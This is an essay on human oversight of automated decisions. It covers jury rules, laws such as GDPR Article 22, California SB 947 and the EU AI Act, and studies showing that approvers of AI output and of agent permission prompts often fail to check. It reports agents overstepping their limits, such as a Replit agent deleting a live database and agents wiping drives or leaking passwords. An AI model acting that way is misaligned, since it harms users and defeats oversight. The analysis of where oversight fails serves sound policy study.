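The Seventh Amendment gives a jury the final decision on the facts but does little to limit who, or what, examines them first. Suppose the FCC replaced its investigators with software that read phone companies' records, decided which companies had broken the rules and calculated the penalties. Under *AT&T*, the Seventh Amendment would probably allow this, because no company would owe anything until the government had proved its case to a jury. If the finding instead let the agency take money directly, *Jarkesy* would forbid it for a claim like fraud, whether software or a person had made the finding.

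Congress might even be able to let the jury start from an agency's findings. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on *Meeker v. Lehigh Valley Railroad* (1915), which concerned a law that let railway customers show the jury an agency's report as prima facie evidence, meaning evidence that is enough to win unless the other side rebuts it. If software wrote the report, the jurors would be a little like the warehouse manager, who sees the system's conclusion before looking at the evidence, though they would at least hear from the accused company.

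Most agency penalties don't come with a fresh trial. Matthew Wiener writes in *A Small Win for Agency Adjudication* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that few regulatory laws resemble the FCC's. Courts usually ask only whether enough evidence supported the agency's findings, not whether they were correct. So where the public rights exception applies, a machine's factual mistake could survive an appeal, although due process and other laws might still give the person fined some protection.

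The Court is now considering how far that exception goes. The Department of Labor fined Sun Valley Orchards, a New Jersey business that employs migrant farm workers, half a million dollars over issues including housing, drinking water and unpaid wages. At the argument on 10 November 2026, the government's lawyer said it would be "catastrophic" if agencies always had to go to court, because they could not afford to enforce the law properly. NPR's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (2026) reports that the justices seemed divided.

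Even a full right to a jury may offer little protection when the fines are small. A phone company can afford to fight a $57 million fine, but most people who get a modest fine in the post will probably just pay it. Speed cameras already work this way, though their fines are state penalties and the Seventh Amendment does not bind the states. The Virginia State Crime Commission's *2025 Annual Report* counts a violation in its speed camera tables as "prosecuted" when police mail the citation, and as "successfully prosecuted" when someone pays.

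## Where is human approval of AI decisions already required or proposed?

Many job dismissals, loan refusals and small fines never reach a jury, so a jury can't catch a machine's mistakes in them. Lawmakers have therefore begun to require that a person take part in the decision itself. Their rules differ most in what triggers them. Some apply only when a machine decides alone, while others apply when the result is bad for someone, when a score may have influenced the person deciding, or when a decision rests on one particular fact. Companies that make AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating other software) have added their own approval steps.

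### Decisions a machine makes alone

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A website's refusal of credit is one example. A company may fully automate such a decision if a contract makes that necessary, the person explicitly consents or a law authorises it. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result. Regulators can fine a company that ignores these rights up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

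In those cases a human reviews the decision only after it is made, and only if somebody asks. The article does not specify what the reviewer must know. In 2018, Europe's data protection authorities added in guidelines that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, should consider all the relevant data, and must offer more than a token gesture.

A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by putting an employee between a score and the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had only supplied a score, and a bank had then refused the loan. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Companies therefore have to consider how much an employee relies on the score, as well as whether an employee is involved.

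The United Kingdom replaced its version of the rule with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Under these articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and a minister can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The articles also allow more solely automated decisions, because a company no longer needs one of the three special justifications unless the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. The company must tell people about the decision, hear their objections and give them a human review if they want one.

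Suppose the warehouse manager approves forty dismissals without opening a single badge record. Under the UK definition, those dismissals would probably count as solely automated despite the manager's approval. That alone would not make them unlawful under these articles, but the company would break the law if it failed to give each worker the safeguards.

California's privacy regulations, which take effect on 1 January 2027, set out in more detail what a human has to do. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover a system only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business without such a person must generally offer either a way to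 opt out or an appeal to someone who can overturn the result. Virginia's 2025 law on AI in criminal justice also requires a human decision-maker, but has no comparable test.

All of these rules give companies an incentive to add a person, because the main duties no longer apply once a human is properly involved. That incentive is sensible if the person reviews the decision carefully. But even the California test requires only analysis and authority, so a manager could analyse the badge records, remain unsure whether the worker lied, and still approve the dismissal.

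### Decisions that go against someone

A second California law, SB 947 (the No Robo Bosses Act), requires a human check on automated decisions only for discipline and dismissal. It also bars employers from using automated systems for certain purposes, such as punishing workers for exercising their legal rights. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described it as the first such law in the United States (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026). Kobie's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) reports that McNerney sponsored it in response to worker-management software that had led employers to fire people by mistake.

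Under *SB 947* (full text at GovBuddy, 2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the system's output or other information, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use output for the decision if it can't be corroborated or if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

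This comes much closer to fact-finding than Article 22 does. The warehouse manager would need support for the claim about the eleven hours and could not simply trust the system. But the manager may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. If the badge reader at the loading dock was broken, its records will support the false accusation again when the manager checks them. A colleague who worked beside her could clear the matter up, but the law does not require the manager to talk to anyone.

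Earlier drafts of the law required more. One version, described in a California Legislature analysis, required a human reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" whenever an employer used a system's output to assist with the decision. Another California Legislature analysis shows that by June 2026 the investigation was required only if the employer relied primarily on the output. The final law kept that narrower condition but did not define "primarily", and it required corroboration instead of an investigation.

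It is stronger on the burden of proof. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the law. The employer must also give the worker written notice that it relied primarily on a system and that a human corroborated the output. The worker can then ask for a description of her own data. The worker in the earlier example might never have learned that a machine was involved.

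The penalty is $500 per violation, which is little for a large employer, although a court can add punitive damages and lawyers' fees. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. Successive summaries of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed a provision letting workers sue for damages themselves. A union contract can waive the law if it does so explicitly and provides its own protection from management by algorithm, whereas a criminal defendant decides personally whether to give up a jury.

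California had already applied a similar idea to medical care. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use software to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so, and must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A health plan that wilfully breaks the law commits a crime.

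SB 1120 appears to let insurers use software to approve care without a doctor, much as the Apprendi rule lets judges find facts that lower a sentence without a jury. Both rules protect the patient or defendant and allow more mistakes in that person's favour.

The doctor's task is also fairly close to an independent finding, because the law lists the evidence the doctor must consider, which comes from the patient's file and not from the software. But the doctor may work for the insurer, and "medically necessary" mixes facts with clinical judgment. Whether a patient has already tried a cheaper drug is a fact, while two competent doctors might disagree about whether six weeks was long enough to try it.

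### Scores that may have shaped the decision

Colorado's SB 26-189 is meant to cover decisions that a human makes but a machine has influenced. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the statute replaced a 2024 law that businesses had criticised for its broad duties to manage risk and assess impacts. The new law relies mainly on disclosure and individual rights.

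The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology whose output someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person in areas such as jobs, lending, housing, insurance and health care. The output must also materially influence the decision, which Zweifel-Keegan explains as being more than a trivial factor and affecting the outcome. The bill's text excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. If the warehouse system produced only a two-line summary of the worker's file and no recommendation, it might fall outside the law, even if the summary omitted the broken badge reader.

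Nobody can observe directly how much a score influenced a manager. The state attorney general's rules, adopted on 19 November 2026, deal with this through a presumption. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the main provisions. If a system produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the state presumes that it mattered. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided, such as evidence that they:

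- independently reviewed substantial information other than the system's output;
- had the time they reasonably needed to do so;
- had the authority and the expertise to conduct their own review;
- reached a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

In an example from the rules, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it by producing evidence of the manager's review. If the manager had just hired the top name on a ranked list, the employer would have no such evidence.

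The Colorado Attorney General's August draft, *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), listed as one factor whether the person deciding saw the primary evidence or only the system's output. This factor separates a manager who checks the badge reader from one who just presses "approve". The draft presumption was narrower in at least one respect, because one of its conditions was that the output and the final outcome agree, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*.

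An independent review therefore serves mainly to exempt an employer from the law. Skipping the review is not itself a violation, but the employer's system is then covered and the employer must meet the duties that follow. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* summarises the main ones. After an adverse outcome, the company must give the person a plain description of the system's role within 30 days. The person can also ask the company to correct false personal data and request a meaningful human review. Under the rules that Staney quotes, the company has 45 days to finish the review, and AI "may not assist" in it.

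Barring AI from the review goes further than most human oversight laws because it forces the reviewer to go back to the evidence. The right to correct data is more limited because, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, it doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores. A rejected applicant can correct a file that wrongly records a gap in employment, but an applicant whose file is accurate can't demand a correction on the grounds that the formula is bad. A jury checking Virginia's risk scores would face the same limit.

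A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules.

Business groups still object. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the state should narrow the presumption to match the statute. He also complained that the state had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" without defining them or making the promise binding. This second complaint seems fair, because a promise not to pursue most violators does little to help a company work out how much review is enough.

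### A match to a face

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act comes closest to putting a question to a jury. It covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or bodies, for example by comparing camera footage with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

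Those two people decide whether the person in the footage is the person in the database. That question has a true answer, and they can look at both images. They don't decide whether to detain anyone or whether detention would be fair. A manager with discretion could decide those things later, just as a judge chooses a sentence after the jury has found the facts. Both people must confirm the match, so either one can block it.

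Article 14(5) requires two people to verify a match separately, which should prevent the second from simply countersigning the first person's answer. The requirement does less to prevent both from deferring to the system. They know it has proposed a match, and Article 14(5) doesn't require them to compare the faces before they learn which candidate it selected. However, another part of Article 14 requires the system's maker to help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

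The largest gap in the two-person rule is its exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies if the rule is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these settings can lead to someone losing their liberty, so the exception may remove the check where people need it most.

Breaking the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The requirements were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them for this class of system to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

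### Approval steps in AI agents

Most laws on automated decisions deal with judgments about people, such as whom to hire. An AI agent may instead delete a file, send an email or buy a plane ticket, and its user may want to approve the action before it happens. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products available as of April 2026 and counted the controls they gave their users:

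| Control | What the user does | Products (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | Sets which folders, services or networks the agent may use | 16 |
| Approval at runtime | Accepts or rejects individual actions as they come up | 15 |
| Written policies | Writes rules for what the agent may and may not do | 14 |

Scope limits work a little like a sentencing range because they fix what the agent may do without any further human finding. A user could let a coding agent read and change anything in one project folder and require approval for everything outside it. The comparison is imperfect because the same person usually sets the limit and grants the exceptions. Wang and colleagues point out that users who click "always allow" keep widening the limits, and that the products offer no principled way to narrow them again.

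They also attribute a well-known accident in July 2025 to permissions that were too broad. An agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a development task because its settings let it change live systems. Requiring approval for deletions might have prevented this, but an agent that asks about everything is also a problem. They say one request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of approval prompts.

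Developers have tried to reserve approval for the actions that matter. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe several designs in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Amazon's agent service lets a developer choose whether users simply confirm an action or take back control, which allows them to change the details before it goes ahead. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject an action.

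In each of these designs, the agent pauses before a consequential action, shows the person what it intends to do, and continues only after an explicit decision that the system records. The person doesn't have to know anything in particular or look at anything beyond the prompt. If they ignore the request, the action does not happen, which is a much more effective sanction than a $500 penalty, but they face no penalty for approving it without reading. Whether people read such prompts is an empirical question, and the companies themselves worry about approval fatigue.

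Singapore's government has proposed a framework for AI agents that, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, asks organisations to require human approval for four kinds of action: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent and anything beyond limits the user has set. If an agent that normally pays invoices of about $200 suddenly tried to pay $20,000, that would be unusual behaviour and probably a high-stakes decision.

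Someone still has to judge whether a particular action is high-stakes or irreversible. If the agent makes that judgment and wrongly decides that an action is neither, the human approver never sees a request. The Apprendi rule has a similar weakness because it depends on where the sentencing limit lies, but a court can work out that limit afterwards from the statute and the verdict. An auditor deciding whether an action was high-stakes has much less to check against.

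Bengio and colleagues also favour relaxing approval requirements as an agent shows it is reliable. This seems reasonable for routine tasks, where a long record of correct actions is good evidence about the next one. The jury rule, however, makes no exception for reliability, so even a judge who had never made a factual mistake would need a jury finding to sentence Ralph Blakely to 90 months.

### Weapons and general human control

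Some of the firmest-sounding government commitments to human control concern nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2023, would have denied federal money for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. It defined such control as requiring a human to decide the targets and the time, place and manner of use.

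A president could comply with either of these and still be wrong about whether an attack was under way. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. He had no authority to launch anything, but he made a finding of fact and passed it on to people who might otherwise have had to decide how to respond to an attack that did not exist.

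The U.S. Defense Department's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. "Informing" should include the work of people who assess a warning. But the review did not require them to check the warning against a separate source or to reach any particular level of certainty.

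The rules for other weapons are less strict. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. A commander might use judgment once, when choosing the area and hours in which a weapon may operate, and let the weapon select targets within them. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended stricter rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest so that a human can supervise them and step in.

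Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, made a more general proposal on 30 November 2026. In a statement from the UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The principle doesn't yet identify which decisions need a person or what the person would have to do, so a country could claim to follow it with anything from a two-person check to an "approve" button.

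### Findings of fact and bare approvals

What triggers a rule does not reliably indicate what the rule requires of the human reviewer. SB 947 and SB 1120 both apply to adverse decisions, but SB 1120 requires a doctor to look at specific evidence about the patient, while SB 947 allows a manager to go back to the system's own data.

| Rule | What sets it off | What a person must do | Does it ask for a finding of fact? |
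|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22; UK Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision by machine alone | Review it if the affected person asks | Not expressly |
| California privacy regulations | A significant decision without human involvement | Hear an appeal, unless the business offers an opt-out or an exception applies | Not expressly |
| California SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal based primarily on a system | Corroborate the output | Yes, but the same data may be enough |
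| California SB 1120 | Refusing, delaying or changing medical care | Decide medical necessity from the patient's details | Yes, mixed with clinical judgment |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | An adverse outcome that an output materially influenced | Review the decision without AI, if asked | Not of any particular fact |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Acting on a biometric identification | Two people separately confirm the match | Yes |
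| Approval steps in AI agents | An action the developer or user has marked | Approve, edit or reject it | No |
| Nuclear and weapons commitments | Using force | Keep control or exercise judgment | No |

Only Article 14(5) makes the next step depend on a single specified fact. A reviewer under the GDPR or Colorado's law may well investigate what happened, but could also uphold a decision because it seems reasonable overall.

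None of these rules sets a standard of proof for the human's conclusion. Two checkers can both confirm a face match that they think is only somewhat more likely than not to be correct. Jurors who were that unsure whether a burglar had a gun would have to treat it as unproved.

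## Do people who must approve a decision really check it?

A log of approvals can't show whether the approver checked anything. To find out, someone has to slip in a bad proposal and see who stops it. Researchers have now done this with doctors and with people supervising AI agents. American courts have a much longer record of judges approving police searches and grand juries approving serious federal charges, but it is harder to interpret because researchers don't plant bad requests in real courts.

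### Green's case against oversight policies

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, from the GDPR to manuals for the risk scores that American judges use. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine. Policymakers justified oversight by appealing to rights and dignity, but they rarely cited evidence that it protected either. When they mentioned research, they usually warned that people rely too much on algorithms.

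Green concluded from that research that people can't reliably do what the policies require. He also thought the policies did harm, because they let an agency defend a faulty algorithm by pointing out that a human makes the final decision, and then blame a junior employee when the decision turns out badly. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he would require it to justify the algorithm in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval.

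His article predates AI agents, and much of the evidence at the time was about simple risk scores. Newer experiments mostly support his claim about people's abilities.

### Reviewers who see a wrong answer first

In a hiring experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés for 16 kinds of job. They had four minutes to review five candidates and pick three to interview. The researchers matched the main candidates' work histories for quality and signalled race through names and club memberships.

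People who saw no AI recommendation, or an unbiased one, chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time. They did so whichever group the AI favoured, and under some conditions even when they thought its recommendations were poor.

The candidates were about equally good, so following the AI was not an obvious mistake in any single case. A reviewer would have to compare many recommendations to notice the bias, and someone who approves them one at a time may never do that. Jurors would have the same difficulty, since they hear only one case.

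Errors in medical advice should be easier to spot, because a single diagnosis can be wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

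| Doctors' results | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the rate of correct first choices in those cases fell by about 29 percentage points, to roughly 62%. On that assumption, the doctors still usually chose correctly despite the bad advice, but it made them much less accurate even though they were free to ignore it.

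Radiologists did much worse in an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures show that long experience only partly protects radiologists from wrong suggestions. They don't measure how often radiologists are misled at work, because a real product with that error rate would be unlikely to last long in a hospital.

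Other studies have found little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the answer and earned more by finishing quickly. Among the nine, the bias was much weaker in studies that tested experts on realistic tasks.

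A trial in real clinics also suggests that doctors don't simply copy a chatbot's assessments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not, and a classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. Copying should have made the notes look different. But the trial did not test planted errors, so it can't show whether the doctors would have caught one.

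Some evidence also suggests that people do better when they start from the underlying material. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters on a real recruitment platform who searched the CV database themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and that more deliberation made the results fairer still. Because they did not start with a list to approve, these recruiters were making something like an independent finding.

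### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Expertise doesn't help much if the expert never opens the file. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna would pay for, and flagged any mismatch. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to sign 50.

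Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and was used for low-cost routine claims to help doctors get paid faster. It also said the review took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care because of it.

This is a fair point about what was at stake, although a patient could still have to pay the bill. It does not explain how a doctor could examine a claim in 1.2 seconds. The software may have been right about most of the claims, but the doctors' signatures were no evidence of that. At that speed, a doctor could hardly consider the patient's history, which California's SB 1120 now requires.

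### Permission prompts

AI agents produce the most data on approvals, because some ask for permission dozens of times a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence that users don't check the prompts, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

The same article describes a test with a known right answer. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and replaced the text of one prompt partway through with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

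Anthropic was announcing an automated check that would replace most of these prompts, so it had a commercial interest in showing that people review them badly. The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and a developer protecting her own company's database would presumably look harder. But Anthropic's figures from ordinary use don't suggest very careful reading either. About 62% of users had at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer.

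Users' own accounts are similar. In the small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 said they clicked "always allow" just to make the prompts go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than from growing trust. If so, a company shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as proof that an agent should have more freedom.

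People did better in an experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the seven.

Another group could set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. Seeing fewer prompts, about 11 each instead of 18, should have left them less tired, but it did not make them stricter. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and most of the excessive actions went ahead because they then approved them. Some of them may simply have liked the extra action,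 and in that case they approved it deliberately.

The gap between 60% in Yan's experiment and 13.6% in Anthropic's is probably partly due to how common the bad actions were. Yan's participants had just practised on examples, and more than a third of the actions they saw were excessive. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long run of harmless ones, which is closer to real work.

Incident reports show what can go wrong when the work is real. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Some agents had wiped whole drives or leaked passwords, while other reports described weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290:

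- In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking.
- In 31, the prompt did not tell the user what the command would do. A few reports involved both problems.

In most of the 105 cases nobody looked at the prompt, and in many of the others looking would not have helped. One of Zhong and colleagues' examples is a request to run a setup script. The prompt shows a short, familiar command, but approving it runs whatever code is in the script, which the user can't see without opening the file. The warehouse manager with a two-line summary has the same problem.

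These reports can't provide a failure rate, because people post about disasters but rarely about those a prompt prevented. They do show other causes besides poor user review. The AI model's own mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and weaknesses in the software meant to restrain it contributed to 218.

### A limited budget of attention

If each request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, asking for more approvals could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple model of this. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to some number of requests, C. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further request, until it reaches 20%. For request number *n*, the chance is:

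r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With C set at 25, the reviewer catches all dangerous actions up to the 25th request, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, 83 of which were risky enough to need approval or blocking. An AI scorer rated each action and sent those above a certain score to the reviewer. If it sends too few, dangerous actions go ahead without review, but if it sends too many, the reviewer gets tired and approves the dangerous ones anyway.

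| Requests before fatigue starts (C) | Safest share of actions to send | Danger missed at that share | Danger missed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each row, the reviewer who sees everything lets more danger through. Turan says this result follows from the fatigue the model assumes and is not a finding about real people. The percentages are high partly because he chose hard cases.

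Anthropic's test gives some evidence that reviewers get worse as they see more prompts. But its testers caught only about 17% of the problems even at the start. If real reviewers are that inattentive from the beginning, fatigue explains only a small part of what they miss, and sending them fewer requests won't fix the rest.

The model also depends on a scorer that can identify which actions are safe to leave out. Turan had three AI-simulated reviewers label the same 125 actions, and they agreed only moderately about which were risky. The cautious reviewer labeled 45 of them safe, while the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe.

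### Three minutes to read a search warrant

Courts had approval systems long before AI agents existed. In the United States, police often need a search warrant, a judge's written permission to search a place or take something from it. An officer gives the reasons in a sworn statement, and the judge decides whether there is probable cause, roughly a reasonable basis for believing the search will find evidence of a crime. The person whose home would be searched normally doesn't know about the request, so they can't respond to it.

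Utah's judges handle nearly all warrant applications online, and the system records when a judge opens each one and when the judge decides. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, used these times to study 33,465 applications filed between March 2017 and January 2020. Judges decided half of them within 183 seconds, and more than a tenth in a minute or less. They approved 93% on the first attempt and 98% eventually, not counting applications that officers withdrew. The researchers compared review times with document lengths and estimated that judges had skimmed or not finished reading at least half of the warrants they approved.

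The Utah courts dispute this. KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026) quotes a statement that the courts had pointed out errors in the data almost a year before publication, and that their own figures show an average of about 12 minutes per warrant. That average is compatible with a median of three minutes. If a judge leaves an application open during an hour-long dinner, the average rises a good deal and the median hardly moves. De Figueiredo and colleagues found many such long reviews in their data. This doesn't settle whether the data also contained the errors the courts alleged.

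The warrant system makes approval easier than refusal. A judge who denies a warrant has to give a reason, while the approval form arrives mostly filled in. Judges also review warrants during on-call shifts in which they handle arrest warrants, protective orders and bail. The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) reported that some groups wanted Utah to require a written explanation for approvals too. That would slow judges down, but approving a warrant would no longer be easier than denying one.

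Electronic systems may also have changed what officers ask for. Tech Policy Press argues that having to see a judge in person used to discourage weak requests. Applications in Utah rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 42 a day in January 2020, although this may be partly because phones and social media have given police more places to search. Reviews were already quick before electronic systems, however. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1985 study that observed 84 warrant proceedings and found that their median length was two minutes and 12 seconds.

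The judges refused about 6% of first applications and spent longer on those than on the ones they approved, so they were not approving everything automatically. But some judges were 15 or 20 percentage points more likely to approve than colleagues in the same district. Since they take turns on call, they should see broadly similar requests, so some judges were probably approving warrants that others would have refused. The researchers also found strong signs that officers timed applications around shift changes to get the judge they preferred.

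Slower reading would not catch every bad warrant application. The judge who approved the 2020 Louisville police raid in which officers killed Breonna Taylor reportedly signed five warrants in 12 minutes. According to de Figueiredo and colleagues, investigators later found that officers had lied in the application. A judge who had spent an hour on it might have noticed how thin the evidence was, but would still have had only the officers' account.

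### Grand juries, before and after 2025

A federal grand jury also hears only one side. It has 16 to 23 members, and at least 12 must agree to indict someone, which means formally charging them with a serious crime. The prosecutor chooses the witnesses, explains the law and usually drafts the indictment. No judge or defence lawyer is in the room, and the Supreme Court held in 1992 that prosecutors need not show grand jurors evidence that favours the suspect. As with a warrant, the standard is probable cause.

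It used to be extremely rare for a grand jury to refuse to indict, and lawyers had long joked about how readily grand juries approved charges. Federal prosecutors pursued about 162,000 cases in 2010, and Justice Department statistics list 11 that prosecutors dropped because a grand jury would not indict. The refusal rate was higher than those numbers imply, because many of the cases were minor ones that no grand jury saw. Prosecutors can also withdraw a case that is going badly.

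In 2025, a grand jury in Washington, D.C., refused to indict Sean Dunn for throwing a sandwich at a federal officer. Grand juries there also refused three times to indict Sidney Reid, whom prosecutors accused of assaulting an FBI agent. Prosecutors then charged both with misdemeanours, which don't need a grand jury, and trial juries acquitted them. In December 2025, two grand juries in Virginia declined within about a week to indict Letitia James, New York's attorney general, after a judge threw out an earlier indictment. In February 2026, a Washington grand jury refused to indict Democratic members of Congress over a video that told soldiers they could refuse illegal orders.

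Grand jurors in 2025 worked under essentially the same rules as those in 2010, so the one-sided hearing can't fully explain the earlier high approval rates. The cases were different, and the jurors may have trusted the prosecutors less. A prosecutor who will later have to prove a case beyond a reasonable doubt has good reason to drop a weak one early, and for decades that probably did more to keep approval rates high than any laziness among grand jurors. Grand jurors could refuse when they wanted to, though this rarely showed in the statistics.

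Reid's case also shows that their refusal is not final, as a trial jury's acquittal is. The prosecutor could ask again.

### When do people refuse?

Trial juries refuse far more often than the other groups. According to the Pew Research Center, 1,379 federal defendants were convicted at trial in fiscal year 2022 and 290, or about 17%, were acquitted. A few of these defendants were tried by a judge without a jury.

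| Who approves | Number of requests | Whose case they hear | Cost of saying no | How often they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users of Anthropic's coding agent | Dozens or hundreds a day | The agent's | Delays their own work | 3% of permission prompts |
| Utah judges | About 280 each in nearly three years | The police officer's | Must state a reason | About 7% of first applications they decide |
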